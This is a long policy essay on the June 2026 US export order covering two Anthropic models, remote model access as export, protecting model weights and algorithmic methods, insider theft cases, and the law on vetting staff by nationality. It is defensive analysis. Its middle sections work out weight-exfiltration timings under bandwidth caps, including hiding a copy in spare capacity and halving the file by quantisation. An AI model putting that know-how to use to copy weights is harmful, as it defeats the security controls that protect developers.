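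On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that neither model needed an export licence any longer, including for deemed exports. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. Lutnick said publicly that the change followed BIS's evaluation of the risks the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor Commerce detailed what the company had changed.

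Fable 5 became available to everyone again on 1 July. Mythos 5 became available again only to US organisations that the government had approved, even though the licence requirement no longer applied. The remaining limit presumably came from an understanding between Anthropic and the government. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards for these models.

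OpenAI accepted a similar limit without an export order. At the administration's request, it first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of government-approved customers, but it did not have to sort anyone by nationality. OpenAI objected to making this the normal process.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two legal provisions in the June letter. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because there is an unacceptable risk of an item going to a "military-intelligence end use" or a "military-intelligence end user". This second provision concerns particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

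On 18 June, four House members from both parties questioned the two grounds for the order in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as section 4817 requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology, and they asked for the facts behind the finding about military intelligence.

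Kessler later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, because is-informed letters do not go through the same process as licence applications. His reason applies to section 744.22, which provides for such letters, but does not obviously apply to section 4817, which has its own procedure.

The larger difficulty with section 744.22 is that a danger from Chinese or Russian military intelligence does not in itself explain why a Canadian needs a licence. Commerce could reply that an intelligence officer might open an account under a false Canadian identity, so a rule limited to a few countries would fail. But the officer could also pretend to be American, and the order did not cover Americans.

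### Whether using a model is an export

Lawyers said the order was new in two ways. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, the law firm Mayer Brown wrote on Mondaq. The export regulations also require technology to be needed for some other item, and the letter did not identify one.

The order's second novelty was treating remote use of the model as an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the servers. A physicist who runs MCNP on Oak Ridge's cloud server is in much the same position.

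BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the provider does not transfer technology or source code to the user. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access. BIS had supported the bill, which suggests it once doubted whether it already had that power.

Harvard Law Review also compares access to a model with BIS's treatment of ordinary programs. BIS explained in 2016 that the possibility of access alone is not a release. The deemed-export rule also exempts object code, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source from it. If sharing object code is not a controlled release despite that possibility, it is hard to see why answering prompts should be one.

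Commerce's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. A user could copy some of the model's abilities this way without seeing the weights. Anthropic has itself accused foreign developers such as DeepSeek of doing this, so the risk is real. But the risk comes from users who send prompts in very large numbers, and the order also covered people who wanted to ask only one question.

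Under a narrower theory, some of a model's answers would count as technology. If Mythos 5 wrote instructions for building a controlled cyber weapon, giving them to a foreign person might require a licence. Rozenshtein considers this arguable, but Lutnick's letter named the two models, not any kind of output.

Some export lawyers defend the government. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology, so the cautious course is to stop the release first and settle the technical dispute later. That is a reasonable defence of the government's speed, but it assumes a release was taking place.

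Anthropic might have argued that the export regulations did not apply because they exclude widely disseminated software, but this argument seems weak. Even MCNP, whose users normally get a copy, does not count as published, and Fable's users do not normally get one.

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Legion said that Fable 5 was integral to its platform and that the order exceeded the government's powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The government withdrew the order a week later, which may have left the judge with little to decide. No ruling in the case is publicly known.

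### The earlier control on weights

The legal case for controlling weights is much simpler, because weights are files that someone can copy and run. The Biden administration added them to the export control list in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule, which also restricted exports of advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* sets out the rule.

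A new classification, 4E091, covered the weights of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ mathematical operations, unless the developer had published the weights. Exporting controlled weights to any country required a licence. BIS would normally approve exports to a group of allied countries, and to companies headquartered there, and refuse the rest.

According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, deemed exports to foreign staff needed no licence if the recipient was a "permanent regular employee" of a company that had its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in one of the favoured countries. American developers presumably qualified too, since it would have been odd to exempt a Dutch company's staff but not an American company's. If so, a Chinese engineer with a permanent job at an American developer could have worked with the weights without a licence. A visiting researcher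 or short-term contractor might not have qualified.

The exemption left personnel security to the developer. This avoided a licensing backlog and let multinational teams keep working, but it offered no protection against theft of the weights by a permanent employee.

The control never took effect in practice, because BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, so they still included 4E091 when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. He relied on other provisions, perhaps because reviving one control from a rule that his department had promised to abolish would have been awkward.

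### What covers weights now

BIS removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, when a new rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the removal and does not mention a replacement control on model weights.

Unpublished weights are probably still subject to the export regulations, but as an unlisted item, which usually needs no licence. An American developer could therefore probably let a Chinese engineer on a work visa use its weights today, unless BIS had sent the developer a letter or the developer knew of a link to military intelligence. The rules for MCNP are stricter.

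The new rule mainly requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. This departs from BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority, made while the Remote Access Security Act had still not become law.

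In the rule, BIS again claims power over remote use, which makes the theory behind the Anthropic letter look less isolated. Its claim is stronger this time because the licence requirement applies to exported physical chips. The rule does not establish that showing a model's answers to a foreign employee in California is an export.

It also gives BIS a new power to send is-informed letters about "specified" items. That provision is part of a rule on chips, so it may not cover model weights. BIS does not publish these letters, and developers cannot easily find out whether a competitor has received one. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the voluntary process.

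Mayer Brown suggested a more predictable alternative. Once the government has identified the technical features that worry it, BIS could put models with those features in 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list. Developers could then check whether a model was covered before launching it.

### The reported plan for an industry-wide bar

The news site The Information reported that, before the Anthropic letter, administration officials had floated barring foreign employees of American AI developers from the most advanced models. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a reprint of an article by Khawam and Schnabel (2026), The Information also reported that industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order of 2 June.

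The report is plausible, but it does not name the officials, and it is unclear how far the proposal got, whether it would have exempted green-card holders, or whether "access" meant the weights or any use of a model. A ban on handling weights would have affected particular teams, while a ban on any use would have prevented foreign engineers from testing the products they were building.

The letter to Anthropic briefly imposed on one company's foreign staff what the officials had reportedly proposed for the whole industry. No public evidence shows that this was its purpose, and the exemption of 26 June suggests it was not, because Anthropic's foreign employees were among the first to regain access to Mythos 5. Khawam and Schnabel point out that the government could still send such a letter about another company's next model. They also note that a presidential memorandum had offered developers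 help with vetting staff a week before the letter, so the administration was sending mixed messages about foreign researchers.

### The nationality rule in practice

Suppose that the four physicists had been permanent employees of Anthropic in June 2026.

| Physicist | Letter of 12 June | Letter of 26 June | 4E091, if BIS had enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian, work visa | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed for Fable 5 only | Probably exempt as a permanent employee |
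| Chinese, work visa | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed for Fable 5 only | Probably exempt as a permanent employee |
| Chinese, permanent resident | No licence needed | No licence needed | Not a deemed export |
| US-Iranian dual citizen | No licence needed | No licence needed | Not a deemed export |

The June letters treated a Canadian and a Chinese visa holder the same way. Almost none of the laboratories' rules on unclassified work do this. A rule that doesn't distinguish allies from rivals is simple to write, but it excludes many more people for each possible spy it keeps out.

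The weapons laboratories had a much easier time with the statutory ban. They had almost four months to prepare, already had a record of every foreign national's citizenship, and could cancel individual badges and accounts. Anthropic had 90 minutes, and by its own account it had deployed its product to hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the briefing on Mondaq. This could help it comply with a future order, but users can lie on a form, and checking documents for so many people would be slow and intrusive. Collecting this data would also not identify people who use the models through a corporate customer's software.

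The government's own first solution, from 26 June, was to approve whole organisations, including their foreign employees, instead of sorting individuals. The AI Diffusion Rule would have done much the same for weights. Americans whose employers were not approved could not use Mythos 5, even though a Chinese engineer at an approved American power company could. This approach is easier to run than a nationality rule, but it depends on each organisation knowing whom it employs.

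The order also cut off access for people who might have helped fix the models. Rozenshtein warned on 15 June that a control on weights could bar some of the researchers Anthropic needed to solve the problem. The company's foreign staff had to wait two weeks for permission to use Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5, the model whose safeguards were in dispute. It is not publicly known how many employees this affected or whether their loss of access delayed the fix.

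## Limiting which staff can reach model weights

Some of the weapons laboratories' controls, such as need-to-know rules and file permissions, apply to everyone regardless of nationality. AI developers could copy them without checking anyone's citizenship. Unlike the June 2026 letters to Anthropic, these controls would also cover staff who are US citizens or permanent residents.

### What a developer has to keep apart

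An AI developer has at least five kinds of material to protect, and different staff need each one:

- Model weights. The company's servers need them to answer customers, and researchers work with them every day, but very few people need a copy.
- Training code, the programs that produce the weights. Many engineers have to read and change it.
- Algorithmic methods, such as how to choose training data or which settings keep a large training run stable. People keep these in documents, chat messages and their heads.
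- Unreleased models. Testers have to use these before the safeguards are ready.
- Results of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone break into computer systems. Detailed results could tell a thief which model is worth stealing and which prompts to try.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, concentrates on weights because they are the product of everything a developer has spent on chips, data and research. It cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure its developers chose before training, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

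Suppose the four physicists join the same developer in different jobs. If access depended only on the job, it might look like this:

| Physicist and job | Weights | Training code and methods | Unreleased models | Dangerous-capability results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian, improves training | Through training tools, without copying | Those for his own project | Can query | Summaries |
| Chinese visa holder, tests for dangerous capabilities | None | None | Can query, with safeguards off | Full results |
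| Chinese permanent resident, runs the servers | Can load them with a colleague's approval | Only the code that runs models | Those close to launch | None |
| US-Iranian dual citizen, builds a coding product | None | None | None | None |

If the Canadian and the dual citizen swapped jobs, they would also swap access. In practice, access is harder to divide by job, because an engineer who has to find out why a training run failed may need the code, the methods and the weights at the same time.

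### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and defined five security levels by which attackers a developer could probably stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. The table gives a few examples.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step login, encrypted disks |
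| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | All copies of the weights on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Staff use weights only through software that makes copying hard; several people approve sensitive access |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware that limits outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for models in public use; supervision of everyone with access |

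RAND's security levels cover insiders only from SL3, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A developer could therefore meet SL2 and still have little protection against its own engineers. RAND also judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, the top level, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is an attempt to turn that level into a standard for AI data centres.

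The levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a major state that had made the theft a top priority. Some experts insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable.

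### Using a model without copying it

The laboratories let some people run a program without reading its source code. This arrangement doesn't carry over directly to AI, because weights are more like the executable than the source code. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, but can learn little from them about how the developer produced it. Giving an employee "only the executable" would therefore mean handing over what the developer wants to protect.

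Oak Ridge's cloud server for MCNP, which gives users results but never the program, is a much better match. AI companies already serve their customers this way. In a statement from around 2023, quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said it gave outsiders access to its most capable models through an API to keep the weights and source code under control.

The same arrangement can work for most staff. RAND points out that people use weights constantly but seldom need to read the whole file. A researcher can start a training run or a test through an interface that offers a few simple operations and has no download command. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need more than its text output, but the interface could take the measurements on the server and return only a small table of results. But a new kind of experiment may need a new operation, which somebody has to write and check first.

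People who can query a model can also copy some of its abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions that the White House has accused China of distillation on an industrial scale. To limit distillation, RAND's SL3 caps the number of queries one set of credentials can make. This cap is easier to apply to customers than to staff, because an employee may send millions of prompts to test a model properly, and that usage can look the same as distillation.

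### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

Separate networks like Livermore's suit AI developers less well, because a model that serves the public has to be online. Even at SL5, RAND would isolate every copy of the weights except those in public use. A developer can therefore isolate an unreleased model much more completely than one it sells.

For weights that must stay connected, the developer can limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind. These limits rely on the file being large. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The copying time in seconds is the number of bits divided by the limit in bits per second. The last column shows the copying time for 5 megabytes of source code, roughly 100,000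 lines.

| Limit on outgoing data | Weights, 1 terabyte | Source code, 5 megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 0.004 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 0.04 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 0.4 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 4 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 40 seconds |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 7 minutes |

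Under a limit that makes the weights take three months to transfer, the source code would take less than a minute. A one-page description of a training method would take about a quarter of a second even under the limit in the last row, and its author could remember it instead of copying it.

The limit on outgoing data must be high enough to let the model's answers through. Suppose customers receive a million tokens of text per second, at about 4.5 bytes each. That comes to 36 megabits per second, so the developer sets the limit at 40. A thief who used only the spare 4 megabits per second could copy the weights in 23 days without slowing anyone's answers. That gives the security team more than three weeks to notice the theft, provided someone is monitoring for it.

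A thief could also halve the copying time by rounding each parameter to half a byte, which shrinks the file and often makes the model only slightly worse. The limit has to apply to the combined rate of all connections leaving the secure computers, since ten connections at 1 megabit per second carry as much as one at 10.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some called them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work, while others said they would seriously harm that work without stopping thieves. Both could be right, because systems differ in how much data they need to send. A service that sends out only text needs little capacity. One that produces video, or a research cluster that regularly sends large files elsewhere, needs far more, and a thief could hide stolen weights in that traffic.

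At SL4, RAND recommends enforcing the network limit in hardware, so that an intruder who takes over the software can't raise it. That limit doesn't stop someone from plugging in a portable drive, and a terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so RAND also recommends banning devices near the machines that store the weights.

### Approvals and supervised sessions

On a laboratory supercomputer, one administrator can give someone access to a code in seconds by adding their name to its access group. If several people must approve access to model weights, an employee who wants them has to persuade or deceive at least one colleague. RAND includes multi-person approval in Security Level 3 (SL3), and Anthropic says it requires two people to authorise access to weights.

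Requiring a second person's approval suits weights better than source code. Programmers open source files all day and couldn't wait for a signature each time, whereas staff should rarely need direct access to the weights if the interface works well. The main danger is that the second person approves out of habit. A teammate who wants the experiment to succeed has the same conflict of interest as a laboratory host. An approver from another team would be more independent but might not understand the request.

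The counterpart of a host or escort is a supervised session, in which a second person watches while an engineer works directly with the weights. Like escorting, this is practical only for infrequent tasks, such as moving the weights to a new data centre. Supervising a researcher who adjusts a model forty times a week would take most of another person's working time. The observer also has to understand the commands well enough to recognise a short script that copies the weights.

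RAND hopes confidential computing will make security depend less on people. The hardware keeps data encrypted in memory while a program uses it, so an administrator who controls the machine can't easily read the weights. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a sensible next step, though it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

### Methods that fit into a conversation

Almost none of these measures protect algorithmic methods. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's report on weights, some of the most important ideas in AI are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The paper's example is the attention mechanism, which lets a model relate each word to the others in a text and is the basis of today's language models.

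Such methods are worth stealing because, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately. Using a stolen method takes chips, data and skilled engineers, but the thief can apply it to every later model. A state with those resources could therefore gain more from the method than from the weights.

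Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for methods, to match those for weights. The main protection is compartmentation, the laboratories' need-to-know rule. At the second level, teams informally limit sensitive work to colleagues who need it. At the third, the company labels documents by sensitivity, lists each compartment's members and has them sign separate confidentiality agreements. The laboratories' Sigma categories work similarly. Both systems would have a weakness at an AI company, because one training run combines the work of many teams.

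AI companies also use internal coding assistants, which the laboratories' older rules were not written to cover. An assistant that can search all of the company's code may answer an employee's innocent question with material from a compartment the employee is not allowed to see. A developer can prevent this by giving the assistant only the permissions of the person using it, but this makes the assistant less useful.

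### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic published the most relevant details in May 2025, when it introduced a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. It described more than 100 security controls. Besides the limits on outgoing data and the two-person rule, these include stricter procedures for changing systems and a block on running unapproved programs on staff computers. Anthropic presented many of these controls as established practice at other security-conscious organisations.

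The measures mainly target capable attackers who do not work for a state. Anthropic's safety policy of that month, since replaced, divided insiders into "basic" ones, who had no access to systems that process weights, and "sophisticated" ones, who had such access or could request it. The policy did not require ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so the two standards are not equivalent, despite their similar names and several shared measures.

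Anthropic understandably distinguishes between engineers who are allowed to work on model weights and those who aren't, since authorized engineers are much harder to stop from copying them. But Wen Ho Lee had legitimate access to some of the codes he copied, so he would have counted as authorized.

In its report on the safeguards, Anthropic also reserved the right to change the measures, or to switch them off for a model that turned out not to need them. All of this is the company's own account, and a list of controls does not show how often an approver refuses a request or whether anyone reads the logs. RAND's recommendations suggest that a developer could test its controls by paying an elite outside team, showing it the system's design, giving it an ordinary employee's access and seeing whether it could get the weights out. Outsiders would learn more from a published summary of the result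 than from the number of controls.

### Linwei Ding and other insiders

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, committed the best-documented theft by an insider at an AI company. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's chips and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer for training AI, but the theft did not involve model weights.

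Around June 2022 Ding was discussing a post as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding his own. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said he hid his ties to both companies from Google and that, while he was in China, he had an intern scan his badge to make it seem he was at the office (Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

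A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyer had argued that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). In August Judge Vince Chhabria let the theft convictions stand but threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

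Prosecutors then asked for nearly six years in prison, and Ding asked for home confinement, according to Atkins (2026), in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports that he was also fined $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

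Limits on outgoing data would hardly have slowed him down. At 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages of plain text come to 6 megabytes, which takes 48 seconds to upload at 1 megabit per second. Even if diagrams made the files a hundred times larger, the upload would take 80 minutes. Blocking uploads to personal accounts would have helped more, as would compartments that kept one engineer from collecting material on so many systems.

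Export law's nationality test would not have stopped him either, because he became a permanent resident in 2021, before he began copying. Showing controlled technology to a permanent resident is not a deemed export.

In August the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but at the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort". If the first description is right, it is worrying for Google, because a disorganised thief was able to keep uploading files for almost a year.

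In an earlier case, Anthony Levandowski took secrets from Google's self-driving car programme. He pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump later pardoned him.

The weights of at least one leading model, and arguably two, had also leaked irreversibly by 2024, according to RAND, which cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. These few cases are weak evidence of how common insider theft is, because a company that catches an employee stealing may prefer a quiet dismissal to a trial that reveals to competitors what it lost.

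### The cost to research

Approving each request for direct access to the weights takes time. If 200 researchers each needed access twice a week and waited half an hour for permission, they would lose a total of 200 hours a week, the working time of five people. A well-designed interface that made nine in ten of these requests unnecessary would reduce the loss to 20 hours. RAND also recommends better interfaces as a way to reduce the conflict between security and productivity.

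Compartments can also waste research time, which is harder to measure. A researcher who doesn't hear that another team's approach failed may spend a month repeating it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the restrictions to become noticeable at their third level and to change how a company works from the fourth, with strict rules on foreign travel, remote work only from approved places, and a ban on AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. Restrictions that protect methods affect more of the working day than those that protect weights, because methods come up in nearly every meeting.

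Developers disagree about limiting staff access to model weights. RAND's interviewees, many of them from AI companies, disagreed most about measures that would slow work or change a company's culture, though RAND did not attribute views to individual companies. Some of the disagreement probably reflects the interviewees' jobs, since security chiefs are held responsible for thefts and research directors for delays in releasing models.

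A developer can also protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at the fourth level and its methods at the second. Its researchers could still discuss their work fairly freely within their teams, while the weights stayed on isolated machines that almost nobody could copy from. The company would have to accept that a determined state could probably learn some of its methods.

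## Whether AI developers may and should vet staff by nationality

An AI developer can limit access to its model weights without considering anyone's nationality. If it also wants to treat foreign staff differently, it must comply with US employment law, which restricts how employers may use citizenship and national origin. The weapons laboratories are allowed to exclude foreigners largely because statutes and government contracts require them to, and few such requirements apply to AI developers.

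### What employment law prohibits

One immigration law, 8 U.S.C. 1324b, prohibits employers with at least four employees from refusing to hire people, or firing them, because of their citizenship status. It protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and recent permanent residents, but not people on work visas. Permanent residents lose this protection if they do not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, which usually happens after five years. Employers may still prefer a citizen to an equally qualified non-citizen.

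Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating by national origin, which is roughly the country a person or their ancestors came from. The law covers hiring, assignments and promotion. In Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing (1973), the Supreme Court ruled that requiring US citizenship is not in itself discrimination by national origin, but it can be if the purpose or effect is to exclude people of a particular origin.

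Together, the two laws make it easier for a developer to defend barring everyone on a work visa from its weights than barring only visa holders of certain nationalities. The blanket rule discriminates by citizenship status, but section 1324b does not protect visa holders from that kind of discrimination. If the developer excludes Chinese visa holders but admits Canadian ones, a court might conclude that it is discriminating by national origin. The blanket rule still carries some risk, because some courts have read an older civil rights law, 42 U.S.C. 1981, as prohibiting private employers from discriminating against non-citizens.

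Of the four physicists, only the US-Iranian dual citizen clearly has full protection against discrimination. A developer that denied her access to the weights because of her Iranian birth would probably violate Title VII. The Chinese permanent resident has had a green card for six years, so section 1324b protects them only if they applied for citizenship in time.

### Why the laboratories may do what developers may not

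Section 1324b allows discrimination by citizenship status when an employer needs it to comply with a law, regulation, executive order or government contract. Title VII has a narrower exception for jobs with a national security requirement under a statute or executive order. Los Alamos can cite such a requirement when it rejects the Chinese visa holder, because Congress has barred him from the site.

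A developer that copied the ban voluntarily could not. Export law might provide a reason if weights needed a licence, and for 18 days in June 2026 the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic required one for two models. But Commerce has withdrawn that requirement and removed the only published classification that named model weights. Even under a licence requirement, an employer only has to get permission before releasing the technology and can still choose whom to hire.

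Developers can't be sure that weights will stay so lightly controlled. Mayer Brown warned in a briefing on Mondaq that, on a broad reading of the June letter, foreign employees who build or maintain a company's AI systems could need licences too. Developers therefore have good reason to prepare, but an employer who excludes people because of a rule that may come later can't yet say that the law requires it.

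Government contracts give developers a stronger basis for restricting some jobs by nationality. In May 2026 eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to deploy their models on the Defense Department's classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Engineers who work on those networks presumably need clearances, so the companies can generally limit these jobs to citizens. These contracts would hardly justify limiting who trains the next public model.

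Proposals in Congress would involve the government more closely without changing this. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601 on 29 September 2026. The bill covers companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million that either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. These companies would have to report how they vet personnel and protect weights, and recertify the information every 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Vincent adds that they would have to report who has access to the weights.

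The bill requires companies to report their vetting policies but lets the companies decide what those policies contain. Its guidance on insider threats would be voluntary. A similar House amendment from June states that contractors would not have to adopt any personnel policy in the guidance (House Rules Committee, 2026). A developer that rejected someone because of such guidance therefore probably couldn't claim that the law had required it.

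### The Justice Department's guidance and General Motors

Employers often misunderstand how export law and employment law interact, and the Justice Department published a fact sheet on this in April 2023. Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are US persons under export law, so an employer can't cite export rules as a reason to hire only citizens. The Department also told employers to keep export checks separate from the check that a new employee is allowed to work in the United States. For the work authorization check, employees choose which of the acceptable documents to show.

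General Motors had combined the two processes. It required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before starting work, although it did not need a licence to share technology with them. In a settlement the Justice Department announced the same month, the company agreed to pay $365,000 and separate the two processes.

An AI developer could easily make the same mistake if it had 90 minutes to find out which of its staff were foreign. It would be safer to ask everyone in advance whether they are US persons, and to ask only those who say no about their citizenship. The Energy Department's questionnaire for people with ties to countries of risk covers much more, including family and foreign money. If a developer gave that questionnaire only to staff born in China, some of them US citizens, it would be sorting staff by national origin.

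### Checks a company cannot run

A developer can verify degrees, call former employers and compare names with public lists, but it can't run the laboratories' indices check, because it has no access to intelligence or FBI records.

Developers have tried to compensate by hiring former intelligence staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have all advertised counter-intelligence jobs in the last couple of years, and most such jobs pay between $200,000 and about $500,000, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of staff and applicants by June 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*, which cites the Financial Times. A former CIA officer can teach engineers to recognise an approach by a foreign intelligence service, but can no longer check applicants against the agency's records.

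California law also limits how discreetly a company can investigate someone. An employer that buys an investigative report from an outside firm must tell the person about the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy. Khawam and Schnabel report in Just Security that Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. His concern is understandable, since a company would have to show a suspected spy what it knew. But the same rule lets an honest applicant correct a report that confuses her with someone else.

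### The government's offer of help

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that offers developers some of the help they lack. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence about threats and improving the security of data centres, but the agencies could meet the deadline without helping to vet anyone.

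The Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank in Washington, had already urged the government to help builders and operators of advanced data centres screen personnel. It argued that companies in a race underinvest in security because protecting themselves against a state would slow them down. On that argument, public help makes sense because much of the harm from a theft would fall on the country as a whole.

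By late November 2026, no agency seems to have announced a vetting service for AI developers. On 7 October, four days after the deadline, Senator Banks wrote to the defence secretary and the White House budget director about insider threats at these companies. He asked which Pentagon offices were responsible for countering the threats and what extra money or staff they needed, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. His questions suggest that any programme was still small, or that he didn't know about it. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some arrangements could be secret.

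Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could withhold sensitive information from the developer and provide only a recommendation about access. This would reduce the conflict with California's disclosure rules, but an engineer who lost access because of a mistaken record could not find out what to correct. People denied a clearance can usually see at least some of the reasons and appeal, and a service for AI companies would need a similar process.

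Agencies may struggle to find enough reviewers. The Pentagon plans to use AI to check the Chinese ties of academics it funds, after a watchdog criticised it for understaffing, according to C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026). David Cattler, who used to lead the agency that screens clearance applicants, said automated tools were useful for finding patterns but human analysts had to assess context and intent. Some academics fear that software will get the dates or nature of old partnerships wrong and repeat the errors of the China Initiative.

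Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that the memorandum also does not mention export controls. A foreign researcher who passed a government check could later need a licence if Commerce sent the company another letter.

### How many staff a nationality rule would affect

No frontier developer publishes how many foreign nationals it employs or how many of them can access its weights. The available figures cover larger groups, and most record where people were born or studied. Kraus (2025) collected several of these figures in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*. Khawam and Schnabel cite two more, from the research centre CSET and from MacroPolo, which tracks where authors at leading AI conferences come from and where they work.

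| Group | Share | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI researchers in the United States who were born or educated abroad | About 70% | July 2023 | Khawam and Schnabel, from CSET |
| Authors at leading AI conferences with a first degree from China | 38% | 2024 | Khawam and Schnabel, from MacroPolo |
| Elite AI researchers with a first degree from outside the United States | About 72% | Cited in November 2025 | Kraus |
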